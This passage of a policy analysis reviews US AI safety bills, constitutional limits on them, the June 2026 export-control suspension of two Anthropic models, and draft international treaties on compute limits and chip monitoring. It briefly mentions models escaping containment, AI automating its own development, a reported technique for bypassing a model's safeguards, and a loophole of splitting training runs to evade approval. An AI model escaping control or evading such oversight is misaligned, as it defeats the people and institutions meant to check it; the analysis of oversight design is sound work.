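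Hashim also credited the draft with improving on FRONTIER, including good provisions on companies' security and on handling models that escape containment or automate AI research. He attributed its weaknesses to Anthropic's recent experience with what he called a capricious executive branch. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argued that Anthropic worried more about enforcement against itself than about the government's ability to enforce rules on everyone.

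FRONTIER would let a political appointee shut down an AI company for weeks before any court could consider whether the danger was real. A president might use that power against a company he disliked, which is a legitimate reason to want a judge involved. A drafter could guard against this without keeping dangerous models in use by letting an order take effect at once and having a judge review it afresh within days. The fear of political abuse is a weaker argument for letting evaluators certify themselves, because licensing an auditor gives the government much less power over a company than ordering it to shut down its model.

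Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied to the critics that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He also suggested that future proposals would address some of their other complaints. The wording may well have been imprecise, but that doesn't explain the rule on deference or the missing licenses, which seem to have been deliberate choices about who should have power.

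### Three bills in December

Opinion in Washington had been moving the other way since the summer's incidents. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were still working in September on a draft that would override state laws, but would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and create a power to block unsafe models. Two days after that report, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders with three minimum demands: binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). All three organizations that had sponsored SB 1047 signed the letter in one form or another.

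Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and a discussion draft followed. On 3 December, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

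| | Anthropic's draft (October) | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Outside evaluation, with no federal standards for evaluators or models | Outside verification, with no binding federal safety standards | No release of an advanced model without approval | Models must meet government safety standards |
| Who evaluates | Private evaluators who certify themselves | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
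| Who can block a model | A federal court, if the Commerce Department proves its case | The government, if the model is dangerous | The regulator, by refusing approval | The Secretary of Commerce, if the danger seems unacceptable |
| Stronger state laws | Overridden | Kept | Kept | Kept |

Trahan dropped preemption for political reasons. Nobody had shown that the July clause was legally defective, though its wording had problems, and constitutional law did not require her to remove it. Bargaining also left the revised bill without Obernolte, who co-wrote the original, as a formal sponsor, although Trahan says they are still talking. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists his July version as still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

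MONITOR would revive licensing, an idea that was popular three years earlier. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. Schiff wrote in September that one of the most promising suggestions he had heard was to place truly independent monitors inside AI companies (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Licensing puts the burden of delay on the developer. If the regulator does nothing, the model stays unreleased, whereas under FRONTIER it goes on sale. But a rule triggered by release does not cover a model that a company uses only in its own laboratories. The SAFE AI Act would cover such a model, because its evaluators would also test models before internal use.

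SAFE is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. Jacobs described it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and Beyer said the sponsors were still asking experts and safety leaders for advice on the text. The draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or the inputs used to develop them. Hashim and colleagues think this power would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. The power to limit inputs may be the most useful part of the clause, because an inspector can count chips and operations.

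Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, the safety standards and the limits on growth would apply from about the end of 2028. Clark, of Anthropic, has said that AI systems might be fully able to improve themselves as early as 2027. On that timetable, the clause meant to slow AI self-improvement would take effect after the process had started.

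Some delay is hard to avoid, because CAISI would need to hire evaluators and write standards before it could apply them. FRONTIER's 180-day deadline for its main regulations looks optimistic for an office with no staff. Congress could shorten the wait by making existing standards binding in the meantime, such as the safety plans companies already publish under SB 53. The executive branch is moving sooner on auditing. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

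SAFE and the other bills are unlikely to become law in their present form. Like the DNA screening bills, they will lapse in January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

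## Which existing laws limit what an AI safety law can do?

If Congress passed one of the December bills, an AI company could ask a court to strike it down. American judges can refuse to apply a statute that conflicts with the Constitution and can cancel a regulation that goes beyond the statute that authorizes it. In 2024 Arbel and colleagues listed free speech, interstate commerce, agency power, government investigations of AI laboratories and antitrust law among the open questions for AI. Courts have settled little about how these apply to AI since then, but older cases about encryption, herring fishing, pork and engineers' fees show which clauses are at risk.

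### Forced disclosure

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. But courts allow laws that make a business disclose facts about its own product. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the government may require disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement has a reasonable purpose and is not too burdensome.

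Courts are much stricter when a law makes a company state an opinion. In 2022 California required social media companies to report whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism and misinformation. X, formerly Twitter, sued. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that this part of the law was probably unconstitutional because it forced companies to take positions on contested political subjects.

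An AI law that made developers publish the probability that their model will cause a catastrophe could fail for the same reason, since experts disagree widely about that number. A drafter can reduce this legal risk by asking for facts, such as which tests the developer ran, what the model scored and which incidents occurred. Most of California's SB 53 follows this approach, but its requirement that large developers publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments is more open to challenge.

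### Licenses and code

A law that requires a license to release a model raises the question of whether a model is speech. In the 1990s the US government controlled the export of encryption software, and Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, needed a license to publish his. An appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, because officials could delay or refuse a license as they liked and no court could review the decision. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, which programmers use to exchange ideas. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) a third court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did.

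Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, seem closer to the DVD program, since nobody reads billions of numbers to learn an idea. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building free speech protections into any licensing system.

The usual protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. To stop a film, a censor must decide quickly, go to court and prove the case there. If judges applied these rules to AI, the July version of FRONTIER would be vulnerable to legal challenge because its provisional orders could last 45 days without court review. MONITOR would be vulnerable too, because it keeps a model unreleased until a regulator approves it. Anthropic's draft, which critics thought too weak, comes closest to meeting the rules. An immediate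 order would be more likely to survive a challenge if the government had to prove its case to a judge within days.

Laws about what people publish with AI have done badly in court. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that federal courts have blocked election deepfake laws in California and Hawaii because the laws could discourage parody and satire. It is less certain whether the words a chatbot generates are speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat them as speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide.

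### What an agency can do with an old statute

For forty years, American courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case about a fisheries regulator that made herring boats pay for the federal observers they carried, although the statute did not clearly allow this. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they still respect powers that Congress has clearly given to an agency.

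Under the *major questions doctrine*, an agency also needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of vast economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court used the doctrine to stop the EPA from moving electricity generation away from coal under a rarely used clause of the Clean Air Act.

President Biden's 2023 order on AI might have failed this test. It required developers to report large training runs under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed to mobilize industry for the Korean War. President Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on it. A reporting requirement is modest, but an agency that tried to license AI models under such a general statute would probably lose in court.

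Congress can avoid the problem by stating the power it wants to give. The herring case is directly relevant to proposals to put evaluators inside AI companies, because a bill that does not make developers pay for the evaluators may leave the agency with the cost. Similarly, a judge would be unlikely to read the word "increase" as a power to lower FRONTIER's compute threshold, which the drafters could have given by writing "raise or lower".

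Congress must also give an agency some guidance on how to use its power, but this test is easy to pass. The Supreme Court has not struck down a statute for lack of guidance since 1935, and it rejected another such challenge in 2025.

### Vagueness

Rudy Stanko won his speeding case because Montana's law did not give drivers fair notice. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the US Supreme Court applied the same principle to a clause in a federal statute that lengthened the sentences of people previously convicted of crimes that involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine an ordinary version of each crime and guess how dangerous it was. The Court struck the clause down, but added that laws that require a jury to judge the risk of something a person actually did usually survive.

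A ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk would therefore be fairly safe, because it concerns a particular model and what its developer did. A law that punished anyone who worked on the kind of system that might lead to human extinction would be more like the clause in *Johnson*.

In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) the Court also said it tolerates more vagueness in business regulation, especially if the penalties are civil, the law punishes only knowing violations, and businesses can ask the regulator for clarification in advance. Drafters can include all three, but requiring knowledge would conflict with Hernandez's view that an AGI ban should apply regardless of what the company knew or intended.

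### Inspections

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical business turned away a federal workplace inspector, and the Supreme Court held that the inspector needed a warrant. "Closely regulated" industries are an exception, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Court counted only four (alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards) and refused to add hotels. A business outside the exception must be able to ask a neutral official to review a demand for its records before it faces a penalty for refusing.

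AI development is unlikely to qualify as a fifth such industry while it has so few rules of its own. The government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act could therefore need warrants if a company refused to admit them. Using private evaluators may not avoid the Fourth Amendment, because in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) the Court applied it to drug and alcohol tests that private railroads gave their workers under federal rules.

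An inspector who shows that a neutral plan selected the site can get an administrative warrant without suspecting anyone of a crime. A judge can issue it before the visit, without warning the company. Congress could also make consent to inspections a condition of holding a license, much as laboratories that keep anthrax must register and admit inspectors.

### State laws and the federal campaign against them

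State laws on AI face two more limits. The first is preemption. A federal statute, or a regulation that a statute authorizes, overrides a conflicting state law, but a presidential order alone does not. The second comes from the Constitution, which gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Courts infer that a state may not favor its own businesses over those of other states, or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefit justifies.

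Pork producers used the Commerce Clause to challenge a California law that banned the sale of meat from tightly confined pigs, nearly all of which lived in other states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), all nine justices rejected the theory that a state law is invalid merely because it has large effects elsewhere. A Texas AI company that has to write a safety plan to sell in California could make a similar complaint but would probably lose too. A careful drafter would tie the duties to models that people in the state can use, treat local and outside developers alike, and accept an equivalent federal filing. SB 53 already allows California to accept federal filings for incident reports.

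On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order meant to discourage state AI laws by "preempting or penalizing" them, in the words of the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The order set up an AI Litigation Task Force, and a memo from the attorney general gave it the sole job of challenging state AI laws, first of all on interstate commerce grounds. The order also tied federal funds to state AI policy, on terms similar to those Congress had considered but not enacted (Orrick, *5 Things to Know About Trump's AI Executive Order*, 2025). It asked White House advisers to work with Congress on a law to preempt state rules (Morrison Foerster, 2025), which suggests that the president cannot override those rules himself.

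The task force's first target was Colorado, where a 2024 statute required developers of systems used for decisions such as hiring to take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and the Justice Department joined it in April 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In addition to its arguments about commerce, the department attacked an exemption for systems that increase diversity, which it argued allowed unequal treatment without the justification that the Constitution requires, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

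Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the state's AI act against xAI until the court had ruled on a request to block the act (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). The state then repealed the original act. Sequeira reported in July that a new federal proposal still singled out the act after its repeal (*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026).

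Minnesota bans AI tools that turn ordinary photographs of people into realistic nude images, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on free speech grounds five days before the law took effect, and the Justice Department supported the company (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend the law. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* attributes the ruling mainly to xAI's three-month delay in suing and its failure to show irreparable harm, so the free speech question remains open. The judge also thought the state's interest in protecting the public clearly outweighed xAI's, as Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reported. xAI has appealed.

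Neither case concerned catastrophic risk, so both are weak evidence about how SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act would do in court. Trump's campaign against state AI regulations has not stopped states from legislating. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI.

### Agreements to pause

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. When rivals agree to fix prices or limit output, courts normally hold the agreement illegal without considering motives. For most other agreements, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefit to it, and public safety does not count as a benefit.

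An engineering society forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". An exception for trades where competition is dangerous has to come from a legislature.

If four AI companies agreed not to train larger models for six months, they would be limiting the supply of new products, and customers could sue under US antitrust law for three times their losses. In 1969 the US government sued American carmakers over a similar agreement not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. An AI pause would have a better motive, but it would also be an agreement between competitors to hold back a technology. Each company may lawfully pause alone, and the companies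 may lobby together for a law that makes everyone pause.

Green-Lowe's list of orphaned policies includes an antitrust waiver, which LawAI suggested in 2021. Under the waiver, the government would promise not to prosecute AI developers for meeting to agree on minimum safety standards. Nobody had drafted a letter for the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division to sign. Green-Lowe thought companies were not very afraid of prosecution, but that executives could use the risk as an excuse to stop engineers from negotiating, especially at a company such as Google that was already fighting antitrust cases.

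The Justice Department can issue a business review letter telling a company whether it would challenge a planned arrangement, but the letter does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection for an actual pause. Section 708 lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors and gives those who follow it a defense against antitrust suits. The U.S. attorney general must first find that no less restrictive agreement would work. The government used Section 708 in 2020 to coordinate medical suppliers during the pandemic.

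A usable pause agreement would name the companies, state the number of training operations above which they must stop, and set an end date. It would also put a federal official in every meeting and forbid any discussion of prices or customers. A lawyer could draft it in a few days, but it would need the president's support.

### Which limits are real obstacles

Opponents of AI laws sometimes present open questions, or arguments that courts have already rejected, as settled law.

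| Limit | Settled | Untested for AI | Mainly a lobbying argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free speech | A law may require plain facts about a product | Whether weights and outputs are speech | All AI licensing is censorship |
| Agency power | Judges interpret statutes for themselves | Whether any existing statute supports licensing | Congress cannot let an agency update a threshold |
| Vagueness | Criminal laws must give fair notice | What "unreasonable risk" means for a model | Every risk-based duty is too vague |
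| Inspections | Most businesses can insist on a warrant | Whether AI could become a closely regulated industry | Government evaluators are unconstitutional |
| Preemption | A presidential order cannot override state law alone | Whether an agency rule could | Frontier AI is already a purely federal matter |
| Interstate commerce | States may not favor their own companies | Whether the costs of a frontier AI law outweigh its benefits | A patchwork of state laws is itself unconstitutional |
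| Antitrust | A safety motive does not excuse a restraint on competition | How a court would treat a short pause | Companies cannot discuss safety together |

The European Union (EU) faces a different kind of limit, because it can legislate only where its treaties give it the power. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules that help the single market to work. Its limits on police use of facial recognition and similar tools rest on a separate article about personal data. In 2000 the EU's top court annulled a ban on tobacco advertising because much of it, such as the part covering ashtrays and parasols, did nothing for trade between countries. Article 114 can support a ban on a product, but a rule with no connection to the market would need another basis. The AI Act also exempts systems used only for military, defense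 or national security purposes. The EU could not extend it to a government's secret military model by redrafting it, because the treaties leave national security to the member states.

### The June 2026 export controls

The American government has taken two AI models off the market without an AI statute. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine powerful new models for up to 30 days before they go to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define which models it covers and leaves that to a classified test of their hacking abilities. Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing.

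Ten days later, on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license before it gave any foreign person access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not sort its customers by nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

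The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the government's account that a trusted company had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* describes a narrow technique that found a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

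The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a license for certain exports and requires no prior public rulemaking. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation against exports that risk reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, although the letter covered foreigners from every country.

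The main legal question is whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export. Export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as exporting it to that person's country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sees only the model's answers, never its weights or source code. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

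The government could reply that foreign laboratories can train their own models on the answers, so access may give away part of the technology. It could also argue, as Rozenshtein suggests, that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, may themselves be controlled technology. He found the authority plausible but untested. The law review essay was more skeptical because, under export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code does not count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct the source code from it.

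A judge applying *Loper Bright* would not have to accept the department's interpretation. But Congress exempted most decisions under the export statute from the usual court review of agency action, so a challenger has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that the department withdrew the controls a week later, after the models had been offline for 18 days, and that Legion dropped its case. No court decided whether the letter was lawful.

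Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the combination of export controls and voluntary testing a de facto licensing system. His main evidence is in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners two weeks after the letter to Anthropic. It got approval for a general release in July. The administration finished its testing framework in early August and has refused to publish it.

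A license normally involves permission, a standard for granting it and a penalty for going ahead without it. OpenAI waited for permission, and Anthropic's experience showed what the penalty might be. There may be a standard, but outsiders cannot read it. Conner's description seems fair for these two companies. It is less clear whether other developers feel bound. The Congressional Research Service warned in July that a voluntary system leaves gaps if major companies decline to take part.

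The secrecy of the government's review system is harder to defend than the power to block models. Anthropic itself has said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in a statute. Tech Policy Press has suggested that the government could publish the abilities that trigger a review while keeping the test questions secret. A nonprofit watchdog is suing for records of the system (Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*).

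The exclusive procedure in FRONTIER's July text would have kept the government from using export controls to address catastrophic risks. Until Congress passes a similar provision or a court rules on the question, the Commerce Department can send another export control letter.

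## What would an international agreement on advanced AI have to specify?

An American statute or export control letter cannot stop a laboratory in Shanghai from training a dangerous model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) gives three reasons for international rules: the supply chain for AI hardware is global, the harms cross borders, and governments that compete with each other may neglect safety.

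A treaty has to settle most of what a domestic law does, such as whom it binds and who checks compliance. It also has to specify when it takes force and what happens to countries that stay out or leave. These terms can determine whether a treaty takes effect and keeps its members. The nuclear test ban treaty's ratification rule has kept it out of force for thirty years, and Canada left the Kyoto Protocol on a year's notice.

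### Three designs

The most complete draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop work on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles, with notes on the treaties they draw on. Scher and colleagues offer the text as an illustration for governments to rewrite, and call its numbers guesses.

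Scholefield and colleagues recommended a "conditional" treaty that would let developers go on building large models unless government auditors found the risk unacceptable. They listed provisions but did not draft treaty wording. Earlier, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) to certify countries whose AI regulation met a minimum standard. One of its twelve authors worked at the Legal Priorities Project, which later became LawAI.

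| | MIRI draft | Conditional treaty | IAIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is counted | Training operations and AI chips | Training operations, with no figure | Training operations and chips, with example figures |
| Who verifies | A new technical body, plus American and Chinese inspectors and spies | National AI safety institutes, perhaps with international inspectors | National regulators, whose work the IAIO checks |
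| How limits change | A director can act at once, but the United States and China must agree within 30 days | The safety institutes revise them | The IAIO updates its standards |
| What non-members lose | AI chips and the machines that make them | Not stated | Markets for products made with AI, and possibly chips |
| When it takes force | Not stated | Not stated | When willing countries start it, with no treaty needed |
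| Cost of leaving | A year's notice and the loss of all large chip clusters | Not stated | Loss of certification, and so of markets |

### Turning superintelligence into a number

MIRI's draft defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". On its own, this definition would have the fault Hernandez found in outcome-based bans, because nobody could prove a violation in time. The article therefore adds that any unauthorized AI development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence. This is good drafting because nobody can measure a developer's purpose, but auditors can measure how many operations the developer used. An inspector has to prove only that number, and a government cannot defend itself by arguing that its model was harmless.

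The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's reporting threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need advance approval, and smaller ones are unrestricted. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, used about three times the 10^24 limit, and 50 to 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025. Many of those can be downloaded, so no treaty could recall them. The draft instead limits further training of existing models to 10^23 operations.

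Chips can calculate at different levels of precision, so a developer might try to lower its operation count by choosing a convenient format. The draft prevents this by counting operations both in a standard 16-bit format and in the format used, and taking the higher figure. But it does not specify whether inspectors should add up separate runs on the same model. A developer could retrain an old model a hundred times, keep each run just under 10^22 operations, and never need approval, although the total would be nearly ten times the limit.

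Other proposals set very different compute thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues list 10^21 operations from Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), and 10^25 from the campaign group PauseAI. This ten-thousandfold range reflects disagreement about how cautious to be as well as ignorance of where the danger starts.

Scher and colleagues cite the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests as a precedent, but it is a poor match because it let both weapons laboratories continue most of their work. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which they also cite, is a closer match. It made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the AI draft would likewise forbid things that companies already do. However, training runs can't be observed from outside a building the way battleships could be counted in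 a harbor.

### Counting chips

For this reason the draft also regulates hardware. A "covered chip cluster" is one with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each government must find every such cluster on its territory, move it into a declared facility and register its location and serial numbers. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

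The figure of 16 chips follows from the training limits. An H100 can do 989 trillion operations a second, so

16 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second

At that rate, someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could reach the approval line of 10^22 operations in about a week, but would need two years to reach the ban at 10^24. This safety margin shrinks as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues estimate that the number of operations needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years of such progress, the same 16 chips could train a model as capable as one trained with 10^24 operations today in under three months.

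According to the proposal, intelligence agencies could probably locate data centers with 10,000 chips, but it is unclear whether they could find those with 1,000, and the search is expected to become quite difficult below 100. The proposed legal limit, however, is 16 chips. To find small clusters, governments would depend on sales records, informers and searches by their own police, and each would have to trust that its rival's police were really looking.

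The definition also has a drafting fault. It covers "any set of AI chips" above the limit, and its list of AI chips includes graphics processors. Networked clusters must be connected or close together, but a "set" seems to have no such condition. Read literally, the definition could treat the gaming computers in a medium-sized town as a covered cluster. It is clearly not meant to cover hobbyists, and a few more words would exclude them.

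The monitoring clauses are based on the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to watch nuclear plants. Chips suit these methods better than uranium in one way, because inspectors could track new chips from the factory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print them.

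Finding out what a chip is doing is harder. An inspector can weigh plutonium, but a chip that answers customers' questions looks the same as one that trains a more powerful model. Training requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model does, at least with the methods of 2025, so inspectors could hinder it by allowing only slow cables between chips. If the inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, the owner must switch them off. The owner therefore bears the burden of uncertainty, as under a licensing law. By the paper's estimate, secure monitoring built into the chips would take another two to five years to develop.

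The draft is out of date in one respect. Scher and colleagues assumed that the models of August 2025 were not capable enough to advance AI research much just by running, but by November 2026 AI companies were using models to develop new ones. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at roughly twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). Scher and colleagues argue that once AI can automate much of its own development, governments must control the running of models as well as their training. Their draft bans the research whether people or models do it, but it has no developed method for detecting a model that is doing it on permitted chips.

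### Banning research

The draft restricts four kinds of research: better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, chip manufacturing, and chip design. A new international office would sort restricted projects into "controlled" ones, which it would monitor, and "prohibited" ones. Nobody in a member country could fund, teach or publish prohibited work. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organizations.

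Scher and colleagues cite the Restricted Data clause of the 1946 Atomic Energy Act and acknowledge that no court has settled whether it is constitutional. They try to avoid the physicists' problem of separating science from weapons engineering by letting researchers ask the office where a project falls. American courts are more tolerant of vague business rules when companies can ask the regulator what a rule covers. But the office could also change the categories, and the draft gives researchers no right to appeal to a court.

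The other precedents are weaker. The Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA led to bans on a few experiments, but its main result was to let most of the research resume. Another cited precedent is a center that Western governments and Russia set up in the 1990s to pay Soviet weapons scientists for peaceful work. Those scientists had lost their salaries, whereas companies now compete to hire AI researchers.

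### Who controls the controllers

Under MIRI's proposal, an Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would run the agreement and decide by consensus. The proposal compares the council to the IAEA's board of governors. That board has 35 members and none has a veto, so in 2006 it could report Iran to the UN Security Council despite three votes against. The two-member council could never find that the United States or China had broken the agreement, because the accused country would have to agree.

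The inspection clause has the same weakness. Scher and colleagues modeled it on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which any member may demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection of another. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council votes within twelve hours to stop it. In MIRI's draft, by contrast, every council member must approve an inspection, so China could block an inspection of a Chinese site.

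They would probably answer that the United States and China will not rely on a committee anyway. The draft requires the technical body to pass everything it learns to both countries, which would also use their own satellites and spies, as the parties to Cold War arms treaties did. That precedent fits a bargain between rivals but offers much less to India or Brazil. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a language model with 2 × 10^22 operations, about two weeks' work for 16 chips, would need written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector.

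The draft goes further than the ozone treaty in allowing limits to change without new ratification. The technical body's director-general can immediately change the training limits, the cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. For example, if a new training method made 10^23 operations as dangerous as 10^24 used to be, the director-general could lower the limit that day, but the old limit would return after 30 days if either power objected. The Montreal negotiators did the opposite with their 50 percent cut, which would take effect unless the parties voted to stop it.

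The council can also amend any article by consensus, and its amendments bind every member, whereas amendments to the Montreal Protocol need national ratification. States may agree in advance to let others amend their obligations, but few legislatures would, and American courts might not enforce the amendments. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that decisions the Montreal parties made after ratification about exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide were not binding law in the United States. Treating them as law would have raised doubts about giving legislative power to an international body.

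Under the conditional treaty, AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would set the threshold and judge the risk. Scholefield and colleagues do not explain what happens if the American institute approves a model and the British one doesn't. The institutes may also be unable to examine companies in each other's countries in depth, because in-depth tests require access to secrets. Scholefield and colleagues leave "unacceptable risk" undefined, and they quote Britain's institute as saying that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. A treaty could instead require developers to prove that their systems are safe, as Miotti and Wasil suggest, but nobody yet knows how to do that either.

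### Staying out, joining and leaving

MIRI's draft would deny AI chips and chip-making equipment to countries that do not join. Those countries could still rent computing power in member countries, under monitoring. The IAIO would go further by having certified countries refuse products whose supply chain involved AI from an uncertified country. Certified countries might have to write this refusal into their own laws to keep their certificates. Trager and colleagues point out that, unlike with ordinary sanctions, governments would have to make an effort to *avoid* enforcing these rules. They took the idea from aviation, shipping and the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering.

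The comparison with aviation is useful but limited, because a customs officer can see where an airplane comes from but not whether a company used an uncertified chatbot to design a chair. Trager and colleagues accept that software would be harder to control than physical goods. They also warn that if one or two large markets left, others might follow. Their proposal excludes military AI, which the other two proposals cover.

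MIRI's draft relies on force as well as trade. With credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence, a member may sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data center. This must normally be a last resort, and the attacker must publicly explain its aims and stop when the threat ends. The other members promise not to retaliate. Earlier treaties usually don't state such threats, but Scher and colleagues argue that stating them strengthens deterrence and lets the treaty limit the use of force.

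The legal argument for this clause is weak. The UN Charter, which overrides other treaties, forbids force between states except in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval. It recognizes self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments extend this to an imminent attack, but it would be hard to extend it to a training run. A treaty also cannot remove the rights of a country that never signed it. The precedents offered are the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and the strikes on Iran in June 2025. They show that governments do such things, but not that the law permits them.

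To leave, a country must give twelve months' notice and invoke the supreme-interests clause that most arms control treaties contain. During that year it must hand over or disable all its covered clusters and its chip-making machines. The authors acknowledge that they know of no earlier treaty with such demanding exit terms. A small country might comply, but it would be strange for the United States to spend a year dismantling its AI industry before leaving. The authors suggest a stronger option, which they left out of the text, in which each power could switch off the other's chips remotely.

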